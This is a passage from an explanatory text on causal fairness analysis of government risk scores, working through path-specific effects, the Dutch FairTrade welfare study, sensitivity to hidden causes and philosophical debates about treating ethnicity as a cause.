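In a case like the linear example, a score that uses only u and v has the same distribution in both groups, so it also satisfies statistical parity. Kusner and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the background terms can be calculated exactly from the file and have no link with ethnicity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the broader claim that counterfactual fairness and statistical parity (also called demographic parity) are basically the same. For example, an office could reach equal selection rates by checking a few randomly chosen members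 of the first group, but this would not give any particular person the score they would have had in the other group.

### The size of each pathway

Under counterfactual fairness, all 9 points are unfair, even if a council has decided that some of the pathways are legitimate. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) instead defines discrimination as an effect along pathways that people have disallowed. A path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when ethnicity changes along the chosen pathways but not along the others. In a linear model, the effect along a single pathway is the product of the numbers on its arrows.

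| Pathway | Calculation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| A → score | 2 | 2 |
| A → X → score | 1 × 3 | 3 |
| A → R → score | 0.5 × 4 | 2 |
| A → X → R → score | 1 × 0.5 × 4 | 2 |
| All pathways | | 9 |

The unfair part depends on which pathways the decision-makers accept.

| What they accept | Unfair part | Corrected score for the person above |
|---|---|---|
| Every pathway except the direct one | 2 | 25 |
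| Only A → R → score | 7 | 20 |
| Nothing | 9 | 18 |

The analyst gets 20 points by setting A to 0 in the equations for X and the score but leaving it at 1 in the equation for R. X is then 2, R is 3.5, and the score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 3.5. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) works through this kind of correction for linear models. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) does the same for more complex models, by correcting the variables on unfair pathways instead of restricting the model's parameters.

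Whether decisions count as fair can depend entirely on which pathways are labelled acceptable. Kareem and Çeliktaş simulated a lender and, in one version, let gender affect approval only through debt and credit scores, which they labelled acceptable pathways. The lender approved 32.1 per cent of men and 25.5 per cent of women, but the share of decisions that would change through forbidden pathways was zero. When they counted every pathway, they found some unfairness.

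Outside linear models, an analyst needs a definition that doesn't rely on multiplying coefficients. For a single mediator M, Nabi and Shpitser give

```
direct effect   = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]
```

E stands for an average. Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome for someone whom officials treat as a member of the second group but who has the mediator value they would have had in the first. Nabi and Shpitser explain the idea with a nicotine patch, which gives the wearer the nicotine a smoker would get, but no smoke. The two effects always add up to the total effect.

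Suppose officials in the welfare office react to ethnicity as well as to foreign income.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Share with foreign income | 10% | 60% |
| Checked, with foreign income | 20% | 25% |
| Checked, without | 4% | 6% |
| Checked overall | 5.6% | 17.4% |

If the first group kept its own foreign income but faced the second group's check rates, officials would check 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.9 per cent of the group. The direct effect is therefore 2.3 percentage points, and the indirect effect is the remaining 9.5. The analyst could instead start by giving the first group the second group's foreign income, which makes the indirect effect 8 points and the direct effect 3.8. Both splits are valid, and they differ because foreign income raises the check rate more in the second group than in the first, and that extra increase depends on both pathways. *Automatic Causal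 Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) shows that the total equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect calculated in reverse, from the second group to the first, and that the order makes no difference in a linear model.

An auditor who reports only one split can choose the more flattering one. *PopResume* (2026), which tests programs that screen job applicants, averages over both orders when it separates job-relevant qualifications from proxies that influence each other. For the welfare office, the same averaging would give a direct effect of 3.05 points and an indirect effect of 8.75. Publishing both splits is safer, since an average hides the difference between them.

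### When two pathways cannot be separated

Another verdict on the linear score is possible. If the police record R is a resolving variable, a decision-maker might accept every effect that passes through it, including A → X → R → score, and reject only the direct pathway and A → X → score. The unfair part would then be 5. In a linear model this is the sum of the effects along the two rejected pathways, but in general no amount of data can determine it.

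The pathways A → X → score and A → X → R → score are hard to separate because they start with the same arrow. To change ethnicity along only one of them, the analyst has to give X two values at once. X must take the value it would have if the person belonged to the second group when it affects R, and the value it would have in the first group when it affects the score directly. No one belongs to both groups, so no one's data include both values.

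Suppose 40 per cent of recipients would have foreign income if they all belonged to the first group, and 60 per cent if they all belonged to the second. For simplicity, R is now an earlier check, and the office has checked everyone with foreign income and nobody else. The score adds 10 points if a file records foreign income, an earlier check or both. Two very different situations could produce these figures.

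| | The 40% are among the 60% | The 40% and the 60% are different people |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, first group | 4 | 4 |
| Average score, second group | 6 | 6 |
| Average if ethnicity affected only the earlier check, through foreign income | 6 | 10 |
| Effect along A → X → R → score | 2 | 6 |

In the first world, 20 per cent of people would gain a check by belonging to the second group, so the average rises by 2 points. In the second world, 40 per cent of people have foreign income, the other 60 per cent have an earlier check, and everyone gets the 10 points. The second world is far-fetched, since it means that joining the second group would take foreign income away from everyone who had it. An expert could reasonably rule it out, which would leave an effect of 2 points. But this would be the expert's assumption, because the records are identical in both worlds.

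A linear score avoids the problem. If the office gave 5 points for foreign income and 5 points for an earlier check, the effect through the check would be 1 point in both worlds, because each part of the score depends on only one value of X.

Statisticians call a variable like X a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their testimony. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved that, in a graph without hidden variables, data determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is no such witness. With the pathways in the linear example, data can determine the effects behind the 2, 7 and 9 point verdicts, because each includes both pathways through X or neither, but not the effect behind the 5 point verdict, which includes only one.

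The welfare office has this problem with foreign income. It accepted the pathway from foreign income to past violations if the violations were intentional, and rejected the one that runs through an earlier check. Both start with the arrow from ethnicity to foreign income, so the office cannot estimate them separately without further assumptions. The same is true of household type. The office could judge the pathways together, or defend an assumption like the one that excluded the second world. It could also check recipients at random for a few years, which would remove the arrow from foreign income to earlier checks in the new data, and the pathway with it.

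*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) studies a substitute quantity that data can determine. It roughly replaces one of the two values of X with a random draw from similar people. In the example with the two worlds, an independent draw would give an effect of 3.6 points. This is useful for summarizing a population but doesn't describe what would happen to any particular person. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) avoids the witness by estimating only the effect that runs directly from the protected characteristic to another mediator, which would be A → R → score in the linear example.

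### The FairTrade study

The best-documented attempt to apply these ideas to government data is FairTrade, a method that Helwegen developed for a thesis at the University of Amsterdam and tested with colleagues on Dutch welfare records. When Helwegen approached several organisations for a practical test, the City of Amsterdam responded immediately, according to van der Sangen in *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making*, and a first trial used about 11,000 profiles from CBS. The later study used 94,274. Nobody has used the resulting model to select people for checks.

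Each profile described someone who had received welfare or had been found to have received it unlawfully. The label was 1 if a municipality had demanded repayment and 0 otherwise, so people with undiscovered violations counted as honest. Helwegen and colleagues balanced the sample so that half the people had a label of 1. They coded ethnicity as western or non-western, using CBS's old categories.

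They interviewed experts and drew this graph, in which Z stands for hidden background such as socio-economic status:

```
A (ethnicity)           → X, R, Y
B (base variables)      → X, R, Y
Z (hidden background)   → X, R, Y
X (ordinary variables)  → R, Y
R (resolving variables) → Y (repayment claim)
```

They then gave each variable a role.

| Role | Variables |
|---|---|
| Base: not affected by ethnicity | Partner's gender, change in purchasing power over the past year |
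| Resolving | Partner under supervision for debt, involvement in weapons, drugs or other crime, repeat offending |
| Ordinary | Age, education, income, income from work or benefits abroad, other benefits, household type, property value, number of parents with a foreign origin |

It would have been more consistent to treat the number of foreign parents as part of the protected characteristic than as an ordinary variable. The definition of the ethnicity variable includes this number, so a model that leaves out ethnicity but keeps this field still has much of the same information.

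Helwegen and colleagues' treatment of age is also awkward. They moved it from the base variables to the ordinary ones, so the graph now implies that ethnicity affects age, and the model would change a person's age when simulating them as a member of the other group. But the groups differ in age because of when people migrated and had children, not because a parent's birthplace changes anyone's age. Moving age was still the cautious choice, because it prevented the strictest models from using age as a substitute for ethnicity.

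### How FairTrade estimates hidden background

In the linear example, an analyst could calculate u and v exactly. Helwegen and colleagues had 78 values per person and did not know the equations, so they had to estimate the hidden background with neural networks, which are flexible formulas that a computer fits to data.

1. An encoder network takes a person's ethnicity and their base, ordinary and resolving variables, and returns a range of likely values for Z. It does not use the label, because a new recipient doesn't have one.
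2. The program draws a value of Z from that range. A chain of decoder networks then tries to recreate the file in causal order: first X from A, B and Z, then R from A, B, X and Z, and finally Y from all of them.
3. Training adjusts all the networks together. They gain points for recreating the real files closely and lose points if the values of Z stray from a standard bell curve. This penalty also pushes Z towards having the same distribution in both ethnic groups.
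4. The analyst can now ask what a file would have looked like with a different ethnicity, by keeping the person's Z and changing A in the decoders for the chosen arrows.
5. A separate network learns to predict the label from only those inputs that the fairness rule allows.

Helwegen and colleagues kept the final prediction separate because a model that learned both tasks at once could get around the restriction, for instance by exaggerating the effects along permitted pathways.

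One version allows only the pathway A → R → Y. The analyst first calculates X as if the person had the baseline ethnicity, then calculates R from that X and the person's real ethnicity. R* is therefore a simulated police record and partner's debt that include the direct influence of ethnicity but not its influence through income or household. This matches the 7 point verdict in the linear example. Helwegen and colleagues point out that their method doesn't work if someone accepts only one of A → X → Y and A → X → R → Y, because X is then a recanting witness.

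### What the fairness constraints cost

In each of 20 random splits, the models were trained on 85,274 people and tested on the other 9,000. The parity score is 1 minus the difference between the groups in the share of people the model labels as receiving welfare unlawfully, so a score of 1 means the shares are equal.

| Inputs | Pathways left open | Accuracy | Parity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | None | 0.547 | 0.981 |
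| Z, B | None | 0.586 | 0.977 |
| Z, B, R* | Only A → R → Y | 0.584 | 0.978 |
| Z, B, R, X | All except the direct one | 0.668 | 0.964 |
| Z, B, R, X, A | All | 0.668 | 0.949 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Ordinary models without a causal structure reached between 0.683 and 0.691, so adding the structure lowered accuracy by about two percentage points before any fairness rule applied.

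Removing ethnicity alone did not reduce accuracy, and it narrowed the gap between groups from 5.1 to 3.6 percentage points. This is what one would expect if the remaining variables, including the number of foreign parents, already contain nearly all the predictive information in ethnicity. An office that deletes the field therefore deserves little credit, since it sacrifices almost no accuracy.

Blocking every pathway narrowed the gap further, to 2.3 points, and reduced accuracy to 0.586. Suppose that 5 per cent of recipients are receiving welfare unlawfully and that each model is equally accurate for people who break the rules and people who don't. About 9.6 per cent of the people flagged by the unconstrained model would be violators, compared with 6.9 per cent for the constrained model and 5 per cent for random checks. Most people flagged by either model would therefore be following the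 rules, and the constrained model would not be much better than random checks.

Adding the resolving variables made no difference, since 0.584 and 0.586 are within the normal variation between runs. But this was a weak test. The model calculated R* from Z, B and ethnicity, so apart from random noise R* could add only what ethnicity contributed. The person's actual police record reached the model only to the extent that the encoder had captured it in Z. The result is therefore weak evidence that a council can leave open whether a police record should be a resolving variable.

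The strictest model still left a gap of 1.9 points between the shares, which would be almost equal if Z contained nothing about ethnicity. Some of the gap may be chance. But Helwegen and colleagues checked that Z was independent of ethnicity by looking at scatter plots, which would not reveal a weak link. An office that wanted to rely on such a model should test for one by training a second model to predict ethnicity from Z.

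The drop in accuracy may also come partly from the test data. The repayment claims in this study depended on whom municipalities had checked, and Helwegen and Braaksma note that correcting for selective checking can lower accuracy on a test set drawn from the same records even if it raises true accuracy.

Finally, the parity score was measured on a balanced sample, where the model labels anyone with an estimated probability above one half. Offices usually check only the people at the top of the ranking, where gaps can be larger. The 5.1 points therefore don't show that a real score based on the same data would treat the groups nearly equally.

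### An audit that failed

Helwegen and colleagues also wanted to audit models that others had built, such as a score bought from a company. They proposed using the trained networks to generate two sets of artificial files that differ only in the effects of ethnicity along unfair pathways. The auditor, who doesn't need to know how the existing score works, runs it on both sets, and any difference between the results is a measure of unfairness.

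The method worked in a simulation, where Helwegen and colleagues knew the true equations. It correctly gave a smaller difference for a logistic regression (a simple statistical formula) with a constant in place of ethnicity than for one that used ethnicity. On the welfare data, the method failed before it could measure any unfairness. The existing models had an accuracy of 0.67 on real files, but on files that the networks had recreated without changing anyone's ethnicity, this fell to 0.57 for logistic regression and 0.54 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Helwegen and colleagues considered the drop too large for any results to be interpreted.

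They deserve credit for reporting this, but it weakens their main results. The recreated files had lost more than half of what made the real ones predictable, and the fair models relied on the same networks to estimate Z and simulate R*. Some of the accuracy that the strictest models lost may therefore be due to poor estimation rather than the fairness constraints. In another test, on partly simulated medical data, the method had difficulty with unusual profiles, which is a serious weakness because risk scoring is mostly a search for such profiles.

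A hidden variable can also contain things its name doesn't suggest. Kusner and colleagues fitted a similar model to 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014. Officers had arrested 12.1 per cent of the white men they stopped and 19.8 per cent of the Black Hispanic men. In the model, arrests, frisks, searches and the use of force depend on race and a single hidden factor called "criminality", which Kusner and colleagues assumed was independent of race. But the factor will also absorb differences in whom officers chose to stop. They present the model as an illustration and don't claim that it has a solid theoretical basis. An agency that ranked people by such a factor would be treating whatever the model left unexplained as a personal trait.

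### Better decompositions

Later methods handle a variable like age better. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) divides a gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts. The spurious part comes from variables that are related to the protected characteristic but are not its effects. Age could be one of these variables, so the analyst would not have to treat it as an effect of ethnicity. The framework also lets the analyst exclude pathways that the law excuses on grounds of business necessity and measure the remaining disparity.

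*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) presents a tool built on this framework and applies it to American census data. It finds a 19 point gap between men and women in the share with high incomes, about 16 points of which is a direct effect. As with any direct arrow, that effect includes pathways the graph leaves out, such as the one through choice of occupation if that field is missing.

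Spurious links can also hide an effect. Nabi and Shpitser imagine job applicants among whom nearly all the men and hardly any of the women have a criminal conviction, and employers who prefer men. The employers hire 5.95 per cent of the people with a conviction and 5.15 per cent of the others, so they do not appear to discriminate against convicted people. If convictions were assigned at random, they would hire 3.5 per cent of the people with a conviction and 12.5 per cent of the others.

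*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) decomposes a gap of 7.9 percentage points in mortgage denial rates between racial groups in New York State in 2022. It attributes 1.9 points to a direct effect and 6.1 to financial circumstances.

| Financial variable | Points of the gap |
|---|---|
| Debt compared with income | 2.4 |
| Credit score | 1.6 |
| Income | 1.4 |
| Loan compared with the value of the home | 0.7 |

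The split between direct and indirect effects is more reliable than the table's figures for each pathway. The study calculated those figures by multiplying coefficients, as in the linear example, and scaling the results to fit the indirect total. This method works best if the variables don't influence each other, but income is the denominator of the debt-to-income ratio. The same objection would apply to a similar table from a welfare office covering income, household type and debt.

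### Reporting a range

When data cannot determine an effect, an analyst can calculate the smallest and largest values that fit the data. In the example with the two worlds, the effect through the earlier check lies between 2 and 6 points. These bounds can be wide but are often informative. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applied them to the reoffending score COMPAS and found that the direct effect of age lies between −0.004 and 0.098. Age therefore probably raises the score for one group or leaves it unchanged.

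*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) bounds how many people a pathway harms, which an average effect does not show. An average of zero could mean that nobody is affected, or that half the people lose as much as the other half gain. The framework is about medical treatments and similar interventions, but the same arithmetic applies to checks. In the office where officials react to ethnicity, the direct effect raised the first group's check rate from 5.6 to 7.9 per cent. The share of the group checked only because of that effect is at least 2.3 per cent, and could be as high as 7.9 per cent if the two check rates covered entirely different people. Even a perfect experiment could not give the exact share, because nobody can be observed under both conditions, but extra information about each person narrows the range.

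Yan and colleagues also show that these shares do not add up like average effects. In one of their examples, the direct pathway harms half the population and the indirect pathway harms the other half, but nobody is worse off overall because each person gains as much from one pathway as they lose from the other. The same pattern could arise in a welfare office if officials were suspicious of one group's names but more lenient about its incomplete forms. Auditors would have to examine each pathway separately to find both problems, because the two cancel out in the overall result.

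A range does not show which values within it are plausible. *Beyond Bounds* (Kim, Cho and Lee, 2026) estimates the probability that a model is counterfactually fair. The method starts with a stated opinion about how likely different causal mechanisms are, draws many mechanisms that fit the data, and counts how often the model passes. If every degree of overlap between the 40 and the 60 per cent were equally likely, the effect through the earlier check would have a one in four chance of exceeding 5 points. But someone who thinks that belonging to the second group never removes foreign income would put the chance at zero. An agency under scrutiny has an interest in choosing the more convenient opinion, so it should publish the bounds alongside the probability.

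Nabi and Shpitser are stricter about effects that data cannot determine. They criticise an earlier method for improvising a correction in such cases, because it could appear to remove discrimination while leaving it in place. They would rather make no correction until a better method exists. That is the right standard for a developer who wants to certify a score as fair, but a council deciding whether to accept a pathway may not need an exact estimate. If it would reject any effect above 1 point, a range of 2 to 6 points is enough to decide. If its limit is 4 points, it needs either new data or a defensible assumption about who would have foreign income.

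## What the causal analysis cannot establish

The ranges in the previous section allow for effects that data cannot determine, but they still assume that the causal graph is correct. If the graph omits a common cause of two of its variables, the estimates can be wrong in size and even in direction.

### A cause that nobody recorded

Suppose welfare officials interview each recipient and then rate how suspicious the case looks. As in the previous section, A is the person's ethnic group and X is their foreign income. U is how complicated their finances are. Officials notice U during the interview, but nobody records it.

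```
X      = A + U
rating = X + U
```

Officials ignore ethnicity, so its direct effect on the rating is zero. Belonging to the second group adds 1 point, all of it through foreign income. But an auditor who has only the group (A), foreign income (X) and the rating will estimate a direct effect of −1. The rating is X + U, and U equals X − A, so the rating equals 2X − A. A regression on group and foreign income fits this formula perfectly and gives −1 as the coefficient on group.

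| | Finances (U, unrecorded) | Foreign income (X) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second group | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First group | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Second group | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A member of the first group needs more complicated finances than a member of the second to reach the same foreign income, and officials give higher ratings to people with more complicated finances. Among people with the same foreign income, members of the second group therefore get a rating 1 point lower, which the auditor would mistake for leniency by officials. If the office corrected for this supposed leniency, it would add a point to the rating of everyone in the second group for no reason.

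The estimate of the total effect is still right. The regression makes the direct effect 1 point too low and the effect through foreign income 1 point too high, and these errors cancel out only because U has no link with ethnicity.

The same mistake can hide discrimination. If officials did add a point for everyone in the second group, the rating would be A + X + U, which equals 2X, and the regression would show no direct effect, even with a million more files.

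### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

The auditor cannot measure U but can work out what different assumptions about it would imply. Suppose the true formula is

```
rating = d × A + b × X + c × U
```

where d is the direct effect of ethnicity, b is the weight officials give to foreign income and c is the weight they give to complicated finances. Replacing U with X − A turns this into (d − c) × A + (b + c) × X. The records show that d − c = −1 and b + c = 2, and every row of this table fits them equally well.

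| Weight of finances (c) | Weight of foreign income (b) | Direct effect of ethnicity (d) | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If officials never find foreign income or complicated finances reassuring, neither b nor c can be negative, so the direct effect lies between −1 and 1. The office could narrow this range by having officials rate some files without an interview. Those officials could not react to U, so the office could work out b from their ratings, provided that officials weigh foreign income the same way with and without an interview.

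This approach is called sensitivity analysis, and it goes back at least to the statistician Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. The analyst assumes a strength for the hidden cause, recalculates the effect, and repeats this for other strengths. Experts then judge whether a hidden cause could plausibly be strong enough to overturn the conclusion.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, tested how much counterfactual fairness depends on assuming there are no hidden shared causes. They built a model that was counterfactually fair on a graph without such causes, then assumed that the unexplained parts of two variables were correlated, as they would be if the variables shared a hidden cause. For each strength of correlation, they recalculated what people's files would have looked like if they had belonged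 to the other group and measured how much the supposedly fair predictions changed.

With the American law school data, unfairness jumped as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, then rose only slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that small errors in the model caused the jump. They found a similar pattern when predicting the health of British health service staff from a 2014 survey. At every strength they tried, the fair model remained less unfair than ordinary models that used all the inputs, or all except race. But they measured unfairness differently for the ordinary models, as the distance between their predictions and the fair model's rather than how much the predictions would change with a person's race.

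Their method covers hidden causes shared by recorded variables such as grades and test scores. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) instead allows for hidden causes that link the protected characteristic to the outcome, to a mediator or to another background variable. Its example is a prediction of prison sentences from data that omit housing, family background and birthplace. For an assumed strength of the hidden cause, it calculates the lowest and highest possible direct, indirect and spurious effects. It does not cover a hidden cause shared by a mediator and the outcome, such as the complicated finances in the welfare example. An office could therefore publish correct bounds that do not address its actual problem.

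Plain comparisons between groups also depend on hidden assumptions. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, looked at 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to test fairness methods. Every dataset had at least one of three defects, and about 60 per cent had all three:

- a label that measures the wrong thing;
- outcomes recorded for only some people;
- another policy of the same organisation that affects the outcome.

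A welfare office would show the last defect if it sent reminders only to some recipients and then recorded more mistakes among the others. Realistic amounts of these defects could make the range of possible values for a fairness measure too wide to be useful. Statistical parity, which compares selection rates, was the most robust measure because it does not use the label. Measures of whether predictions are equally reliable in each group were the most fragile. Auditors therefore have a good reason to report the gap in selection rates first and the explanation of the gap second.

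Sensitivity analysis cannot show how strong the hidden cause is, but it can support a conditional claim, for example that officials treat the second group more harshly unless the weight they give complicated finances is below a stated value. People who know the interviews can then dispute that value.

### No test data for another ethnicity

An office can test a prediction of unlawful receipt by checking the person, but it cannot test a prediction of what that person's file would have looked like if they had belonged to another ethnic group. Helwegen and colleagues acknowledged this in their study of Dutch welfare data and used statistical parity as a partial substitute. Their method assumes that the causal graph is correct, that the model has captured hidden background factors well enough and that the effects along unfair pathways can be determined from data. A model can predict repayment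 claims accurately even if all three assumptions are false.

The way people enter the data makes one common assumption especially doubtful. Suppose the two groups are equally large, but employers turn away healthy applicants from the second. The welfare file might then contain 100 ill people from each group, but 50 healthy people from the first and 150 from the second.

If the second group's 250 recipients had belonged to the first group, 100 of them would have had jobs and no welfare file. It makes little sense to ask what risk scores those 100 would have had, but a model trained on recipients' files will still produce scores for them. Most such models assume that the second group's recipients would, on average, have had files like those of the first group's recipients. That assumption fails here because two thirds of the first group's recipients are ill, compared with 40 per cent of the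 second group's, and switching groups would not make anyone ill.

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that this assumption treats a protected characteristic as if an experimenter had assigned it at random. In the law school data, it implies that if the men who applied had been born female, they would have had the same grades and test scores as the women who applied. That seems unlikely, since some of them might never have applied, and in the 1950s many would not have gone to college at all.

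They also imagine an applicant whose disability halves their study time. Someone who gets good grades anyway is probably exceptional, but the model treats them as an average applicant without the disability. The formal analysis covers only sex at birth, which is close to random in the whole population. They consider the assumption even less reasonable for race, and migration gives a similar reason to doubt it for the Dutch categories.

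An office can still test some of the graph's predictions, such as how selection rates would change if it removed foreign income from the score or stopped checking shared homes more often than other homes. It can make the change for a random half of its files and compare the results. A successful prediction supports the arrows involved, but it does not verify what any individual's file would have contained if their ethnicity were different.

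### Whether ethnicity can be a cause

Courts often ask a causal question about discrimination. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) quotes a 2020 US Supreme Court ruling's instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". It is easy to change the ethnicity field in a file, but scholars disagree about what it would mean to change a person's ethnicity.

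The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin defended the rule "no causation without manipulation", under which something counts as a cause only if an experimenter could change it. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) contrast this rule with the view of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs. Pearl argues that something can be a cause even if no one can change it in practice.

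If Holland and Rubin are right that a cause must be something that can be manipulated, the causal diagram should have no arrows from ethnicity. The arrow from foreign income to the score can stay, because the office could ignore foreign income. An auditor could still compare the two groups' scores and calculate how the gap would change if the office did so, but could not describe the gap as an effect of ethnicity.

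#### Perceived ethnicity

A common way around the problem is to study what a decision-maker *believes* about someone's ethnicity, since an experimenter can change that. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, trace the idea to James Greiner and Rubin, and give the example of changing the name on a job application. The graph then looks like this:

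```
perceived ethnicity                  → official's choice
income, household type, police record → official's choice
```

If the cause being studied is an official's impression of a person's ethnicity, income and the other variables are no longer mediators, because they existed before the official formed that impression. This approach suits the step at the Dutch student finance agency DUO where employees chose students by hand. The agency could give employees identical files with different names and measure the difference in their choices.

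The approach is much less useful for a score that a computer calculates without names or ethnicity. Nobody perceives the person's ethnicity during the calculation, so changing that perception cannot change the score, and every such score passes the test. An agency that adopted this definition for its scores would stop looking at indirect pathways.

It is also unclear what an official perceives. A Moroccan surname may suggest a religion, a neighbourhood or a level of education as well as an ethnic group. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* accepts that researchers can test for discrimination, but argues that any test depends on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment. If a study uses Moroccan surnames that are common among well-paid professionals, the researchers must decide whether to count the official's impression of social class as part of the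 effect of ethnicity.

#### A bundle of elements

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow describe race as a bundle of elements, some of which can change even if the bundle cannot. In the welfare office's graph, this would mean replacing the single ethnicity variable with several, such as birthplace, language, surname and religion. An auditor could then estimate the effect of one element by comparing members of the same group who differ in it, such as Turkish Dutch recipients whose Dutch is good and those whose Dutch is poor. In Rotterdam's fraud model, this would give a finding about language, which is more precise than a general claim about ethnicity. The separate effects would not add up to an overall effect of ethnicity, because the elements overlap and may matter more in combination.

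#### Parts rather than effects

A causal graph assumes that each arrow represents a separate mechanism, so that an analyst can change one and leave the rest as they are. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption is false for categories such as sex and race, because many of their supposed effects are part of what those categories are.

Their example is Catholicism. A graph might show being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection of Christ. The analyst could then replace Mass with a Saturday synagogue service for all Catholics and assume that being Catholic still meant the same thing and had the same other effects. But Mass and belief in the resurrection are part of Catholicism, as hydrogen atoms are part of a water molecule. Individual Catholics can skip Mass without changing what Catholicism is.

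They also ask why discrimination by sex is worse than a dislike of attached earlobes. An admissions officer who turns away people with attached earlobes is irrational and unkind, but attached earlobes have no social importance. If people who had them were steered away from mathematics and into worse jobs, having them would mean something different, and rejecting someone for them would be a different kind of wrong. A causal graph that gives sex a direct effect separate from such social patterns therefore leaves out what makes that effect discrimination.

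If they are right, some arrows in the welfare office's graph point to parts of a category rather than its effects, and the distinction between direct and indirect effects loses much of its meaning. They would replace the causal graph with a diagram of what makes up the category, and then debate which parts an institution may act on.

The Dutch tax authority's use of mosque donations as a sign of fraud fits this argument well. Giving to a mosque is part of practising Islam, so it would be odd to call the use of donations an indirect pathway from religion. The argument is weaker for a small German pension, which a person has because they once worked in Germany and could lose without any change in what it means to belong to their group. An auditor with 315 inputs would need a procedure for deciding which features are parts, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't offer one.

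#### What the counterfactual leaves open

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what it means to imagine a person with a different ethnicity. Suppose a woman born in Rabat to Moroccan parents wants to know what her score would have been if she were Dutch by background. She could mean the same woman with a Dutch surname, a woman born in Rabat to Dutch diplomats, or a woman born in Rotterdam to Dutch parents. The three would differ in language, pension and years on the population register, and so in their scores. No data can show which is the right comparison.

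Kasirzadeh and Smart also argue that switching race while keeping the rest of a person fixed fits a biological view of race, which most scholars reject, and fits poorly with the view that history and power created racial categories. They allow counterfactuals but want developers to write down which view of the category they hold, whom they consulted, what they keep fixed and why. In the welfare office's case, developers would need to define the ethnicity variable in writing, and a different definition might change the results.

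#### Changing a signal

*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) keeps the causal test but applies it to a signal for race, such as a surname, instead of race itself. This adds a variable to the causal graph between ethnicity and the decision. Whether something counts as a signal for race is partly a social and moral question, so the approach is compatible with the view that race is socially constructed.

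Testing the effect of an ethnic signal suits government scores better than testing the effect of perceived ethnicity, because a computer can react to a signal without perceiving anything. An auditor can remove the surname ending "-ic" from a set of files, run the tax authority's selection again and count the changes. The journalists who examined Rotterdam's model did something similar when they altered the language fields in copies of the data. Such a test shows exactly how the formula responds to the signal, but deciding whether the signal stands for ethnicity requires a separate argument, such as the one the journalists made from national statistics.

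The disagreement matters most for the causal arrows that start at ethnicity. An auditor can state that a score gives points for foreign income, and that 60 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other have it, without settling what ethnicity is. The claim that a particular person would have scored 18 instead of 27 in the other group is much easier to dispute, because it requires a definition of what changing that person's ethnicity means, as well as the right equations.

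### When a causally fair policy is worse for everyone

Even a perfect causal analysis might lead to a bad policy. Nilforoshan and colleagues imagine a college with a limited number of places. Everyone who cares about its admissions wants students who will graduate. They value diversity to different degrees, but none of them opposes it. A policy is "strongly dominated" if all of them would prefer another policy that fits within the limit on places.

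*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* proves that policies meeting several causal definitions of fairness are strongly dominated for almost every possible population of applicants. These definitions include counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, which blocks only the pathways judged unfair. The best policies admit everyone above a cut-off, which can differ between groups. A fairness definition ties the groups' cut-offs together, and the number of places then fixes them, so at most one policy could be both fair and undominated. That policy would meet the definition's remaining requirements only by a coincidence that a tiny change in the population would undo. In the paper's simulation of 100,000 applicants, each fair policy produced fewer graduates and less diversity than an available alternative.

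#### From fairness to a lottery

In some cases, the only counterfactually fair policy is a lottery. Suppose the welfare office knows only each recipient's group and whether they have foreign income. Ten per cent of the first group have it, and 60 per cent of the second. Assume that belonging to the second group gives some people foreign income and takes it away from nobody. Counterfactual fairness requires that recipients with the same group and income status have the same chance of a check as they would have had, on average, in the other group. In this example, only giving everyone the same chance meets that requirement.

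1. Suppose second-group members with foreign income have the highest chance of a check.
2. In the first group, some of these people would have foreign income and others would not. Their average chance there can equal the highest chance only if both kinds of first-group member have that chance.
3. Second-group members without foreign income would not have it in the first group either, so they must have the same chance too.

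Everyone therefore has the same chance of a check. The same argument applies if another kind of recipient starts with the highest chance.

Now take the earlier case in which foreign income predicts violations (10 per cent against 2 per cent) and the office makes 1,920 checks.

| | Lottery | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Checks, first group | 960 | 1,000, all with foreign income |
| Checks, second group | 960 | 920, all with foreign income |
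| Violations found | about 92 | about 192 |

The alternative finds twice as many violations and checks fewer people from the second group. Anyone who wants both will prefer it.

#### Replies to the argument

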